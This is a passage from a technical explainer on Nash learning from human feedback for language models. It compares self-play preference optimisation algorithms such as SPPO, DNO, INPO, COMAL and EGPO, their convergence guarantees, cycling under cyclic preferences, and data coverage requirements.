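Response 1 gains probability at first, just as it does under IPO. But as response 1 becomes more common, response 3 faces it more often and so wins more often. Response 1 also faces response 2, its easiest opponent, less often. Response 3 has the highest win rate as soon as response 2's probability drops below 0.2. This happens after seven rounds, when the policy is about (0.46, 0.18, 0.36). Without a penalty, later policies cycle around the equilibrium instead of converging to it.

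With fixed uniform data, the win rates would stay at 0.567, 0.433 and 0.5. Repeating the update t times would give the same policy as running IPO once with tau = 1/t, and the probability of response 1 would approach 1 as t grows.

New data also makes it possible to tell examples A and B apart, which DPO and IPO cannot do with any amount of uniformly sampled data. The first round is the same for both examples because their win rates are the same. In the second round, response 3's win rate rises to 0.504 in example A and falls to 0.498 in example B. Detecting such a small difference would take more than 20,000 judgements of response 3, but the difference grows as the policies diverge. In example B, response 1 always has the highest win rate, so its probability keeps rising until the policy gives no other response.

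### A fixed point instead of a minimum

The sequence stops if a round returns the policy it started from. Setting pi_{t+1} = pi_t = pi in the update, the step size drops out and leaves

pi(y) proportional to reference(y) × exp( P(y beats pi) / tau ),

which is the condition for the regularised equilibrium given earlier. Without a penalty, a policy that gives every response some probability stays put only if all the win rates against it are equal, and they must then all be one half. In example A this is true of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and of no other such policy. "Always response 1" also stays put, though it is no equilibrium, because the update can never revive a response whose probability is zero. The starting policy must therefore give every response some chance.

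Each round minimises a loss built from the current policy's samples. The equilibrium is the policy that already minimises the loss built from its own samples, rather than one loss chosen in advance.

The distinction is easy to miss in online IPO, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, derive by making one change to IPO. They sample both responses from the current policy at every training step, while keeping the reference policy fixed. When computing the gradient, they ignore how changing the policy affects the samples. They prove that this gradient is zero exactly at the regularised equilibrium. On average, it also points in the same direction as the gradient for self-play, in which the policy is trained to increase its penalised win rate against a frozen copy of itself.

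Calandriello and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the minimiser of the online loss, which is true only if the samples are held fixed. In the earlier case of two responses, where one wins 60 per cent of comparisons, the reference policy is uniform and tau = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives the better response a probability of 0.73. If the samples also change with the policy, the average loss is lowest when that probability is about 0.69. A more even policy draws fewer pairs of identical responses, which have a higher loss, so it can reduce the average loss without being a better reply to any opponent.

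### Why fresh data is not enough for DPO

Making DPO online in the same way does not generally lead to the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with two responses, online DPO's solution matches the equilibrium only if the responses tie. In the example just given, online DPO gives the better response a probability of 0.98, the same as offline DPO, because the sampling distribution does not affect DPO's solution when there are only two responses. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the usual reward-maximising policy remains a stationary point of online DPO.

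If developers instead reset the reference policy to pi_t at the start of each round, mu and the reference policy are both pi_t. As noted earlier, a policy that gives every response some probability then stays the same from one round to the next only if it is the unpenalised equilibrium. This fits Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that DPO might find the equilibrium on average if developers repeat it often enough on fresh comparisons from the current policy.

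The steps are too large, though. When preference probabilities are near one half, DPO with a penalty weight of 0.1 moves the policy about as far as the update above with eta = 40. In example A, minimising the loss fully in each round takes the policy from uniform to about (0.93, 0.004, 0.06) and then to about (0.22, 0, 0.78), which is close to jumping between best replies.

Swamy and colleagues also trained a policy on three options with cyclic preferences, using a reward model that they kept updating during training. The policy usually ended up choosing a single option, while their self-play method found the equilibrium almost exactly. The test doesn't show whether DPO would do the same, since the reward model learned from stored earlier behaviour as well as from the current policy.

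### One learner with a changing reward

The method in that test, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), uses the update with tau = 0. The standard way to solve such a game is to train two learners against each other, which tends to be unstable and requires keeping two models in memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner can play both sides. Because the preference function is symmetric, two copies that start from the same policy have the same win rates, so they make the same update and remain identical.

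The proof works for any no-regret algorithm, including exponential weights. An algorithm is no-regret if its average payoff falls short of the best fixed policy's by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. For all such algorithms, the guarantee applies to the average of the policies over the whole run.

In practice, SPO uses w_t as a reward that changes with the policy, and trains the policy with standard reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues trained simulated robots this way. The reward for each new attempt was the share of comparisons it won against a queue of recent attempts, typically 10 to 100. The queue works only when every attempt is at the same task. With a language model, answers to different prompts aren't comparable, so the developer has to generate and compare several responses to each prompt. Swamy and colleagues left this to later work.

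### Playing against a mixture with the reference policy

Nash-MD, the algorithm that came with the original proposal for Nash learning from human feedback, keeps the KL penalty and changes the opponent. The MD stands for mirror descent, the family of algorithms to which the common update belongs. The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

mix_t(y) is proportional to pi_t(y)^(1 − eta × tau) × reference(y)^(eta × tau).

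In Nash-MD, the next policy is proportional to mix_t(y) × exp( eta × P(y beats mix_t) ). The common update also starts from this mixture, and the only difference is that Nash-MD measures win rates against the mixture instead of pi_t. This simplifies the proof that the last policy converges and strengthens its bound.

For language models, the practical version replaces the full update with small gradient steps. It draws y from the policy and y' from a mixture that gives the reference policy a fixed share beta of the exponent, then changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

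P(y beats y') − 1/2 − tau × log( pi(y) / reference(y) ).

Calandriello and colleagues show that if beta doesn't shrink during training, the trained policy is the best penalised reply to the mixture, not to itself, so it is not quite the regularised equilibrium. The mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a heavier penalty, tau / (1 − beta). With beta = 0.125, one of the values they tried, the penalty is 14 per cent heavier than tau.

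IPO-MD combines the two approaches by applying the IPO loss to pairs drawn from the mixture. It has the same fixed points as the practical Nash-MD, but its gradient may be less noisy because every comparison adjusts the probabilities of both responses.

The mixture is hard to sample from because its normalising constant is again a sum over all responses. In practice, developers mix the two models' predictions one token at a time and renormalise after each token. This gives a different distribution over whole responses, because the normalising constants depend on the tokens chosen so far. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling from the current policy alone.

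### Regressing on win rates

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use almost the same name as SPO for a method they developed independently, abbreviated SPPO. It also takes the update with tau = 0, but it fits each response separately instead of taking differences between pairs. The policy generates K responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them all with each other, and the average result gives an estimated win rate for each response. Training then minimises

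average over y of ( log( pi(y) / pi_t(y) ) − eta × (estimated w_t(y) − 1/2) )².

A response that beats the current policy half the time keeps its probability, and one that wins more often becomes more likely. Wu and colleagues see this as an advantage over pairwise losses, which control only the relative probability of two responses and so may make both less likely.

The normalising constant reappears when the loss uses single responses. Wu and colleagues replace its logarithm with eta/2, which is a good approximation for small steps because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half. In the first round of example A with eta = 1, the true value is 0.501 and the approximation is 0.5. Larger steps make the targets inconsistent. With eta = 10, the target probabilities for the three responses are 0.65, 0.17 and 0.33, which add up to 1.15. No policy can match all three, so the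 loss cannot reach zero and the fitted policy differs from the exact update.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives the SPPO loss differently, as a form of imitation learning in which the policy imitates the preference model's judgements instead of an expert's behaviour. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lets the preference model change between rounds and proves that the average policy still approaches the equilibrium if the preference model stabilises fast enough.

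Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues, returns to pairs and uses a logistic loss in place of a squared one. For two responses, the policy implies a preference

1 / (1 + exp( −(1/eta) × [ log( pi(y) / pi_t(y) ) − log( pi(y') / pi_t(y') ) ] )),

and training fits this to the target 1 / (1 + exp( −(w_t(y) − w_t(y')) )). The two are equal for every pair exactly at the next policy of the common update with tau = 0. Since the target already contains the win rates against pi_t, the pairs themselves can come from anywhere, including a stronger model that acts as a teacher. With limited data the source does matter. The error bound of Rosset and colleagues grows when the sampled pairs miss the responses on which the fitted and the exact policy disagree, which is an argument for sampling near the current policy.

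Rosset and colleagues also show that each exact step produces a policy that beats the previous one, with a win rate of at least 1/2 + (1/eta) × KL(pi_{t+1}, pi_t). In example A the policy after one round beats the uniform policy in 50.3 per cent of comparisons. This guarantee is useful to a developer who wants every release to improve on the last, but it doesn't measure progress towards the equilibrium. In the sequence "always response 1", "always response 3", "always response 2", "always response 1", each policy also beats the one before it, although the last is the same as the first.

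Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), developed by Zhang and colleagues, uses the loss with the target eta/2. It includes the KL penalty and requires only the winner of each pair of responses, so a human judge could supply the data directly.

| Method | KL penalty | Source of the responses | What training fits | What it needs from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | No | Current policy | A policy with a high win rate, by reinforcement learning | Win rate of each response |
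| Nash-MD | Yes | Current policy, against a mixture with the reference | Gradient steps on the penalised win rate | Preference for each pair |
| Online IPO | Yes | Current policy | Difference in log-ratios to the reference | Preference for each pair |
| SPPO | No | Current policy | Log-ratio of each response to the current policy | Win rate of each response |
| DNO, in theory | No | Any policy with good coverage | Difference in log-ratios to the current policy | Win rate of each response |
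| DNO, in practice | No | Current policy and a teacher | DPO loss on clear wins | A rating of each response |
| INPO | Yes | Current policy | Difference in log-ratios to the current policy and the reference | One winner per pair |

### Where training departs from the theory

The practical version of DNO differs most from its derivation. In each round, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and a strong model such as GPT-4 rates them alongside a response of its own. The model is then trained with the ordinary DPO loss on only the pairs with a large difference in rating, with the current policy as the reference.

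DPO treats the recorded winner as certain to win, which sets the target to 1. In the theoretical loss, the target cannot exceed 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Rosset and colleagues bring it closer to 1 by multiplying both the win rates and 1/eta by a constant c, which leaves the exact update unchanged. For two responses whose win rates differ by 0.5, c must be about 6 for the target to reach 0.95. Training needs more data when c is larger, so they keep only the pairs with large differences.

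Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt this procedure from its description and listed the approximations it relies on. A large gap on a rating scale from 0 to 6 may not correspond to a large gap in win rate. Their judge, GPT-4o, sometimes returned fewer ratings than there were responses. Each batch of responses is sampled from the policy at the start of a round, so the responses become out of date as training proceeds. They conclude that the practical procedure lacks the exact procedure's guarantees.

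A more basic difficulty is that if the judge rates each response to a prompt with a single number, its judgements within that batch cannot form a cycle. The procedure then cannot detect cyclic preferences, which the game was supposed to handle better than a reward. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the method handles such preferences.

In practice, INPO follows its theory more closely, but it also selects its training pairs. The proof requires each pair to be two independent draws from the current policy. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt, ran a knockout tournament with a preference model, and trained on the overall winner and the overall loser. This takes 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare all eight with each other. But the winner and loser are not independent draws, so the average loss over these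 pairs no longer equals the loss that the exact update minimises.

All these methods also stop early. The guarantees for SPO, SPPO and theoretical DNO concern the average of many policies after many small steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues each trained for three rounds. On example A with eta = 1, three rounds of the exact update reduce the duality gap from 0.13 to 0.09, but they also raise response 1's probability to 0.40, which is further from its equilibrium value of 0.2 than it was at the start. Developers also don't usually deploy an average of policies, which would mean storing all of them and picking one at random for each response. The practical versions of SPO and DNO return the policy that did best on validation data, and INPO returns the last policy.

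*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* points out that a model that learns only from its own samples can also keep missing good responses that it rarely produces. The exact update would raise the probability of such a response in every round in which it beats the current policy more often than the other responses do. But it may never appear in a finite sample, in which case no judge compares it with anything.

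## Whether the last policy settles or cycles

Developers usually deploy the final policy from training, but the guarantees for SPO, SPPO and the theoretical version of DNO apply to the average of all the policies in the run. A method has average-iterate convergence if that average approaches an equilibrium, and last-iterate convergence if the final policy does. When preferences form a cycle, the average can converge while the policy never settles.

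### Why plain self-play circles the equilibrium

Plain self-play multiplies the probability of each response by exp( eta × w_t(y) ), where w_t(y) is the response's win rate against the current policy, and then rescales. Suppose that some equilibrium policy p\* gives every response a positive probability, as in example A. Each step then satisfies

KL(p\*, pi_{t+1}) = KL(p\*, pi_t) + KL(pi_t, pi_{t+1}).

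The last term is positive whenever the policy changes, so every step moves the policy further from p\*. The equation holds because every response ties with p\*, so the responses' win rates against pi_t average one half when weighted by p\*. They also average one half when weighted by pi_t, because pi_t ties with itself. The average change in log-probability is therefore the same under both weightings. Under pi_t it is −KL(pi_t, pi_{t+1}) by definition, and under p\* it is the fall in the divergence from p\*.

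With infinitely small steps, the extra term would vanish and the policy would circle p\* at a constant divergence. With eta = 1 in example A, a lap close to the equilibrium takes about 81 rounds and widens the circle by more than a quarter. With eta = 0.1, a lap takes about 810 rounds and widens it by 2.5 per cent. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the policy keeps moving outward even if the step size decreases over time. It drifts towards the boundary, where some responses have almost no probability. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes erratic fluctuations there. A language model in this state would give nearly the same answer for many rounds and then switch to another.

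The drift does not occur in every game. Bailey and Piliouras also show that if no equilibrium uses all the responses, the probability moves onto the smallest group of responses that contains every equilibrium. If there is a Condorcet winner, that group has one member, so the last policy of plain self-play settles.

The average converges because no response can keep beating the policies in the run by a clear margin. Each round adds eta × w_t(y) to the log-probability of y, minus an amount that is the same for all responses, so a response that kept winning this way would eventually have a probability above 1. No response can therefore win much more than half its comparisons against the average policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that with a suitable step size the duality gap of the average after T rounds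 is at most 4 × √(D / T), where D is the largest KL divergence that any policy can have from the starting policy. For three responses and a uniform start, D is log 3, and the bound reaches 0.1 after about 1,760 rounds.

Storing all 1,760 policies to deploy that average would take about 28 terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. Averaging the parameters into a single model gives a different policy, because even with one parameter per response, it averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers typically run only about three rounds, so they could deploy the mixture directly. But after three rounds the bound on the duality gap is 2.4, which guarantees nothing because the gap can never exceed 1.

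### Repeated IPO and DPO

Chen and colleagues study what happens when a developer runs IPO again and again, and each trained policy influences the next round's data and reference policy. Two settings control the feedback. The share lambda of the samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The exponent alpha determines how closely the round's reference policy follows the current policy instead of the original reference. If eta is one over the weight of the KL penalty within a round, the next policy is

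pi_{t+1}(y) proportional to pi_t(y)^alpha × reference(y)^(1 − alpha) × exp( eta × P(y beats mix_t) ),

where mix_t is the sampling distribution. When all samples come from the current policy, this is the update behind INPO, for a game whose penalty is tau = (1 − alpha) / eta. A developer who refreshes the reference more fully is therefore solving a game with a smaller penalty, whether or not they think of it as a game.

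Chen and colleagues first take a symmetric cycle of three responses, in which each wins its favourable contest with probability 1/2 + a. With a uniform reference and a uniform fixed source, the uniform policy is a fixed point. It is unstable whenever

alpha² + (eta × lambda × a)² / 3 > 1,

and a policy that starts near it then oscillates instead of returning. If alpha = 1, this happens at every step size. If alpha = 0, lambda = 1 and the favourite wins 60 per cent of the time, it happens when eta exceeds 17.3, which means a penalty weight below 0.058 in each round.

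They also prove a guarantee for any preferences. The process converges to a single policy from any starting point if

alpha + (eta × lambda / 2) × N < 1,

where N is the spectral norm of the matrix of values P − 1/2, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. N is 0.17 in the 60 per cent cycle and 0.33 in example A. The condition is cautious. In the cycle with alpha = 0 and lambda = 1 it requires eta below about 11.5, although the fixed point withstands small disturbances up to 17.3.

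Adding data from a fixed source makes the process more stable, but it also changes where the process settles. In example A with a uniform reference, alpha = 0 and eta = 10, sampling only from the current policy gives the fixed point (0.39, 0.17, 0.44), which is the regularised equilibrium for tau = 0.1. If half the samples come from a uniform source, the fixed point is about (0.47, 0.14, 0.39), which is closer to what a single round of IPO returns.

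When preferences are strongly transitive, the policy may collapse onto one response. Chen and colleagues prove that if alpha = 1, the policy converges to always giving the top-ranked response, provided that neighbours in the ranking have different win probabilities against at least one opponent. If alpha is below 1, some probability remains on other responses, but it shrinks as eta × lambda / (1 − alpha) grows. In example B with a uniform reference, eta = 10 and all samples from the current policy, raising alpha from 0 to 0.9 increases the fixed point's probability for response 1 from 0.55 to 0.99.

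Always giving the top response is an equilibrium of the unpenalised game, so a model that does this has succeeded at the game, although Chen and colleagues treat it as a failure because the model loses diversity. A developer who wants varied answers needs a penalty or a different objective, since a better algorithm for the same game would also collapse to the top response.

Their analysis of repeated DPO leads to the same qualitative conclusions. They also simulated repeated IPO for 3,000 rounds on matrices built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score individual responses on several qualities. Each matrix covered four responses, and of those they kept, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive. On the cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillations grew with alpha and with eta × lambda, though it varied widely between matrices. On the transitive ones, the final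 policies were nearly deterministic.

These matrices are more artificial than the phrase "real preference data" suggests. For each pair of responses, Chen and colleagues picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores on it into a probability. One comparison might depend on helpfulness and the next on verbosity, which can produce a cycle that no group of judges would show when comparing whole responses. The simulations support the theory of the dynamics, but they are poor evidence of how common cycles are.

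### What a fixed KL penalty guarantees

With a fixed reference policy and a positive tau, the last policy settles if the step size eta is small enough. The pull towards the reference shrinks any deviation by an amount proportional to eta, while the outward drift is proportional to eta², so the pull outweighs the drift when eta is small. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) show in *COMAL* that if eta is at most tau / (tau² + 0.5), the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks at a linear rate, meaning that each round multiplies it by at most 1 − eta × tau / 2.

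The constant can be close to 1. At the largest permitted step, the guaranteed bound on the divergence halves about every 70 rounds for tau = 0.1 and every 6,900 rounds for tau = 0.01. A developer can bring the duality gap of the unpenalised game down to epsilon by choosing tau in proportion to epsilon. The number of rounds needed then grows roughly as 1 / epsilon².

The last iterate of Nash-MD also converges to the regularised equilibrium. Munos and colleagues contrast this with ordinary mirror descent, whose guarantee is for average regret. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) includes a comparison in which Nash-MD's error falls as 1 / T at best and, with a constant step size, levels off at a value of order eta / tau.

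All these results show convergence only to the regularised equilibrium, which can lose to a policy further from the reference. Reaching the equilibrium of the original game requires either a penalty that shrinks to zero or a different kind of update.

### Refreshing the reference with COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization

COMAL solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. Repeated IPO with alpha = 1 also moves its reference every round, yet it spirals outwards. The difference lies in the opponent. In plain self-play, the new policy responds to the old one. In COMAL, the solution of each penalised game satisfies

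pi_new(y) proportional to pi_old(y) × exp( P(y beats pi_new) / tau ),

so it responds to itself. The argument used for plain self-play now gives

KL(p\*, pi_new) ≤ KL(p\*, pi_old) − KL(pi_new, pi_old),

and every refresh brings the policy closer to the equilibrium. The table shows KL(p\*, pi) in example A from a uniform start.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play, eta = 10 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
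| COMAL, solved exactly, tau = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

COMAL's policies in this run are (0.39, 0.17, 0.44), (0.32, 0.12, 0.56) and (0.24, 0.11, 0.65), spiralling in towards (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Tau no longer affects the final policy, only the path to it. Near the equilibrium, each refresh removes about a fifth of the remaining distance with tau = 0.1 and nearly nine tenths with tau = 0.01, but the penalised game takes longer to solve when tau is small.

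Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that COMAL's last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but they don't give a rate. Their result holds even if each penalised game is solved only approximately, as long as each stage makes sufficient progress. They assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. A language model can produce gibberish with some tiny probability, and it is hard to imagine an equilibrium that includes gibberish. The assumption also fails when there is a Condorcet winner. However, the inequality above holds for any equilibrium, so a weaker assumption may be enough.

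One test used a preference cycle in which b beats a and c beats b, each 90 per cent of the time, and a beats c 80 per cent of the time. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all moved away from the equilibrium in widening cycles. INPO settled at the regularised equilibrium, with a constant gap in the original game. Only COMAL reached the original equilibrium.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same two-level scheme in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. They call the reference policy a magnet, and their inner algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, is INPO's update with a differently defined step size. The inner algorithm converges to each regularised game's equilibrium at a linear rate, and these equilibria converge to the original game's, again with no rate given. Because a developer can't easily tell when a regularised game is solved, Wang, Ma and colleagues update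 the magnet after a preset number of steps.

Their practical version differs from this in a way that matters for cycles. To keep only one extra model in memory, it uses the magnet as the opponent too, and replaces both at each refresh. Between refreshes the policy then trains against a frozen opponent, and the exact updates lead from pi_old towards

pi_old(y) × exp( P(y beats pi_old) / tau ), rescaled.

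This is a step of plain self-play with eta = 1 / tau, or with a smaller eta if training stops early. The practical version would therefore spiral outwards on example A if its updates were exact. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that refreshing the magnet gave a better language model than keeping it fixed, but their comparison doesn't test whether the policy settles when preferences are cyclic.

### Looking one step ahead

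COMAL's step is stable because it uses win rates against the policy that the step produces. Extragradient and optimistic methods estimate those win rates instead of solving a whole game to find them.

EGPO, the method of Zhou, Fazel and Du, takes a trial step with the usual penalised update. It then measures win rates against the trial policy and uses them to take the real step from the same starting point. If there are K possible responses and eta is at most 1 / (tau + 2K + 1), the divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls by a factor of 1 − eta × tau per round. This limit on eta hardly depends on tau, whereas the limit for the ordinary update shrinks in proportion to tau. With exact win rates and a uniform starting policy, EGPO can therefore use a tiny tau and reduce the gap in the original game to epsilon in about 1 / epsilon rounds instead of 1 / epsilon².

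The dependence on K is a weakness for language models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^100 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the guaranteed step size is effectively zero.

Each round of EGPO needs two batches of comparisons, one against the current policy and one against the trial policy. But unlike methods such as INPO, it doesn't have to minimise a loss in every round. For a policy with one parameter per response, a single gradient step on a version of the online IPO loss reproduces the exact update, provided the pairs in that loss are drawn from a uniform distribution over responses. Zhou and colleagues approximated uniform sampling for a language model by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position.

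In simulations with exact updates, EGPO's gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. Its advantage was largest at tau = 0.01, the smallest penalty shown. With larger penalties, the ordinary update did about as well.

Optimistic methods avoid the second batch by extrapolating from the previous round. The update is

pi_{t+1}(y) proportional to pi_t(y) × exp( eta × (2 × w_t(y) − w_{t−1}(y)) ).

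If a response's win rate is falling, the optimistic update extrapolates the fall and raises the response's probability by less than plain self-play would. In example A with eta = 1, plain self-play increases the distance from a nearby equilibrium by about 0.3 per cent each round. The optimistic update reduces it by about 0.3 per cent each round, which halves it in roughly 230 rounds.

This rule is optimistic multiplicative weights. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) showed that its last iterate converges. ONPO, from Zhang and colleagues, applies the rule to language models, fitting two policies to the same batch of comparisons in each round. The gap of ONPO's average policy falls as 1 / T, compared with 1 / √T for plain self-play. If the equilibrium is unique and eta is at most 1/8, the last policy also converges to it at a linear rate, without a penalty in the game.

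Uniqueness is a strong assumption because it fails whenever the equilibrium uses an answer with two wordings that judges treat as identical. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead assume that some equilibrium uses every response. They prove that the method converges at a linear rate after an initial phase that may be long.

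Their bound on the initial phase depends on the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the method approaches, which is 0.2 in example A. This gives a factor of 1 / 0.2^6, about 16,000, where an earlier bound has 3^20, about 3.5 billion. With 100 responses, the smallest probability is at most 0.01, so their factor is at least a trillion. They believe the bound is far from tight. But they also cite a result by Cai and colleagues that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions per player, so no single rate can cover all games.

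In simulations by Chen, Zhou and colleagues with 10 responses and one parameter per response, optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly on every game. With 100 responses and a neural network, it still did better than the alternatives. ONPO, SPPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization failed to converge in the same tests. Since ONPO and optimistic multiplicative weights share an update rule, ONPO's failure must come from its implementation. They suggest that ten gradient steps for each inner loss were too few, though the three methods that failed already took three to ten times as long to run as the single-step ones.

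| Method | Game it solves | Guarantee for the last policy | Main assumptions | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's update, fixed reference | Penalised | Linear rate | Step size at most about 2 × tau | One batch, one loss to minimise |
| COMAL | Original | Converges, no rate | An equilibrium uses every response | A full inner run per refresh |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, in theory | Original | Converges, no rate | Inner runs are long enough | A full inner run per refresh |
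| EGPO | Penalised | Linear rate | Step size below 1 / (2K) | Two batches, two gradient steps |
| EGPO with a tiny tau | Original, approximately | Gap of epsilon in about 1 / epsilon rounds | As above, with a uniform start | Two batches, two gradient steps |
| ONPO | Original | Linear rate | Unique equilibrium | One batch, two losses to minimise |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Linear rate after an initial phase | An equilibrium uses every response | One new batch, two gradient steps |

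### Neural networks, noisy judges and few rounds

The guarantees in the table are for policies that can set the probability of each response separately, and most also assume exact win rates. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions for online IPO. The policy's response probabilities depend on shared parameters, and the algorithm receives only individual judgements instead of exact win rates.

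They prove that the last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium if tau × m is at least G², where G bounds how fast the probabilities change with the parameters and m measures how strong the gradient remains when the policy is far from optimal. If tau is too small, the policy may become unstable, because its opponent is a copy of itself that changes just as fast. Like COMAL, they add a second penalty that ties the policy to an earlier version of itself, which removes the condition on tau. They also keep the original reference, so the target is still the regularised equilibrium. Their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, uses a running average of past parameters as the second anchor.

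Even so, the policy only comes within a certain distance of the equilibrium, and that distance depends on how well the network can represent the necessary changes. Tiapkin and colleagues verify their conditions for policies with one parameter per response and for a class of parametrisations with well-behaved gradients, but a transformer may not belong to that class. The proof for noisy judgements also needs batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps taken, so ten times as many steps require about a hundred times as many comparisons in total.

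EGPO's theorem adds a noise term of 4 × sigma² × log(3K) / tau to the divergence, where sigma² measures the noise in each estimated win rate. More rounds do not reduce this term. With three responses, tau = 0.1 and one judgement per response in each update, it is about 22, far above the divergence of a uniform policy in example A. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2,200 judgements per response in every update. The theorems for ONPO and optimistic multiplicative weights assume no noise. According to *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026), last-iterate convergence is well understood when feedback is exact, but a learner that sees noisy results from single plays must also handle estimation errors and keep exploring.

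Training runs are also much shorter than the theory requires, and their steps are much larger than it allows. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained for 18 rounds, which they describe as unusually long, and COMAL refreshed its reference every six rounds. In the first six, eta was 500 and tau about 0.0007. For that tau, their theorem allows an eta of at most about 0.0013. At these settings, the exact update meets Chen and colleagues' condition for instability even on a three-way cycle in which each favourite wins only 50.3 per cent of the time. Real training moves the policy less than the exact update would, because it stops long before it has minimised the loss.

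At the same setting, iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply in the seventh round when started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but raising 1 / eta to about 0.1 kept them stable. Oversized steps would explain the deterioration, although the same methods stayed stable on Qwen2.5-7B with 1 / eta at 0.002. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama's extensive earlier training made it easier to destabilise. A drop in win rate doesn't show that a policy is cycling, and nobody can compute the duality gap of a full language model to check.

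## How much comparison data the equilibrium needs

A developer can avoid the limits of DPO and IPO by fitting a preference model and solving the game it defines. Unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses would be enough, but no dataset for a language model comes close to that. When a pair is missing, the preference model extrapolates from other comparisons, whatever its training loss, so it matters a lot which comparisons a method can do without.

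### Coverage, and why one good policy is enough when there is a reward

Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that a policy gives. If the compared responses come from mu, the coverage coefficient of a policy pi is

coverage(pi) = sum over y of pi(y)² / mu(y).

The coefficient equals 1 when pi is the same as mu and grows as pi favours responses that are rare in the data, so a low coefficient means good coverage. For a policy that always gives the same response, the coefficient is 1 divided by that response's share of mu. If the response makes up 1 per cent of the data, the coefficient is 100. If a policy uses a response that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

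When a reward exists, data that cover one good policy well are enough for a pessimistic learner. Such a learner gives each policy the lowest average reward that is plausible given the data, then picks the policy with the highest estimate. If the data cover the best policy well, its estimate is close to its true reward. The chosen policy's estimate is at least as high, and its true reward is no lower than its estimate, so it is almost as good as the best policy even if most other responses are missing from the data.

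DPO lacks this protection, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show with an example. One response makes up half the data and has a reward of 1/2. Two others are so rare that they may not appear at all. One of the two has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and the developer doesn't know which is which. If DPO guesses wrong and tau is small, it puts most of the probability on the bad response. Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes the implicit reward from tau × log( pi / reference ) to

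tau × ( pi / reference + log( pi / reference ) ).

The added term grows much faster than the logarithm, so the policy can't move as far towards rare responses. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and tau is well chosen, the policy falls short of any other policy by an amount of order √(C / n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues also trained a small model to summarise posts, using a weak penalty and four passes over the data. The model won 52 per cent of comparisons against a baseline when trained with their method and 0.5 per cent when trained with DPO.

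### Two preference functions that fit the same data

For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee. In their construction there are four responses, but the data contain only the first three, which all tie with each other. Two preference functions fit these data equally well and differ only in how often response 4 wins:

| | 4 beats 1 | 4 beats 2 | 4 beats 3 | An equilibrium policy |
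|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preference function | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Always response 1 |
| Second preference function | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Always response 2 |

If responses 1, 2 and 3 each make up a third of the data, both equilibrium policies have a coverage coefficient of only 3. But more comparisons can't show which preference function is true. Always giving response 1 loses every comparison with response 4 under the second function, and always giving response 2 loses every comparison with response 4 under the first. The best compromise gives responses 1 to 4 with probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and has a duality gap of 0.25 under both functions. Any other policy has a larger gap under at least one of them, so even a learner who knows that one of the two functions is true can't guarantee a smaller gap.

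The same data would be enough if the preferences came from a reward. The ties would mean that the first three responses have equal scores, so response 4 would do equally well against each of them. If we also knew that the data cover a best policy, response 4 could not have a higher score than the other three, and any of them would be a best response. With general preferences, even if we know that the data cover an equilibrium policy, we can't tell which response would be preferred to response 4 at least half the time.

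### Comparisons with every challenger

To confirm that a policy is an equilibrium, we have to know how it does against every challenger, because any missing result could be a loss. Pessimism about rare responses doesn't solve this, since an opponent can use the responses that the learner avoids.

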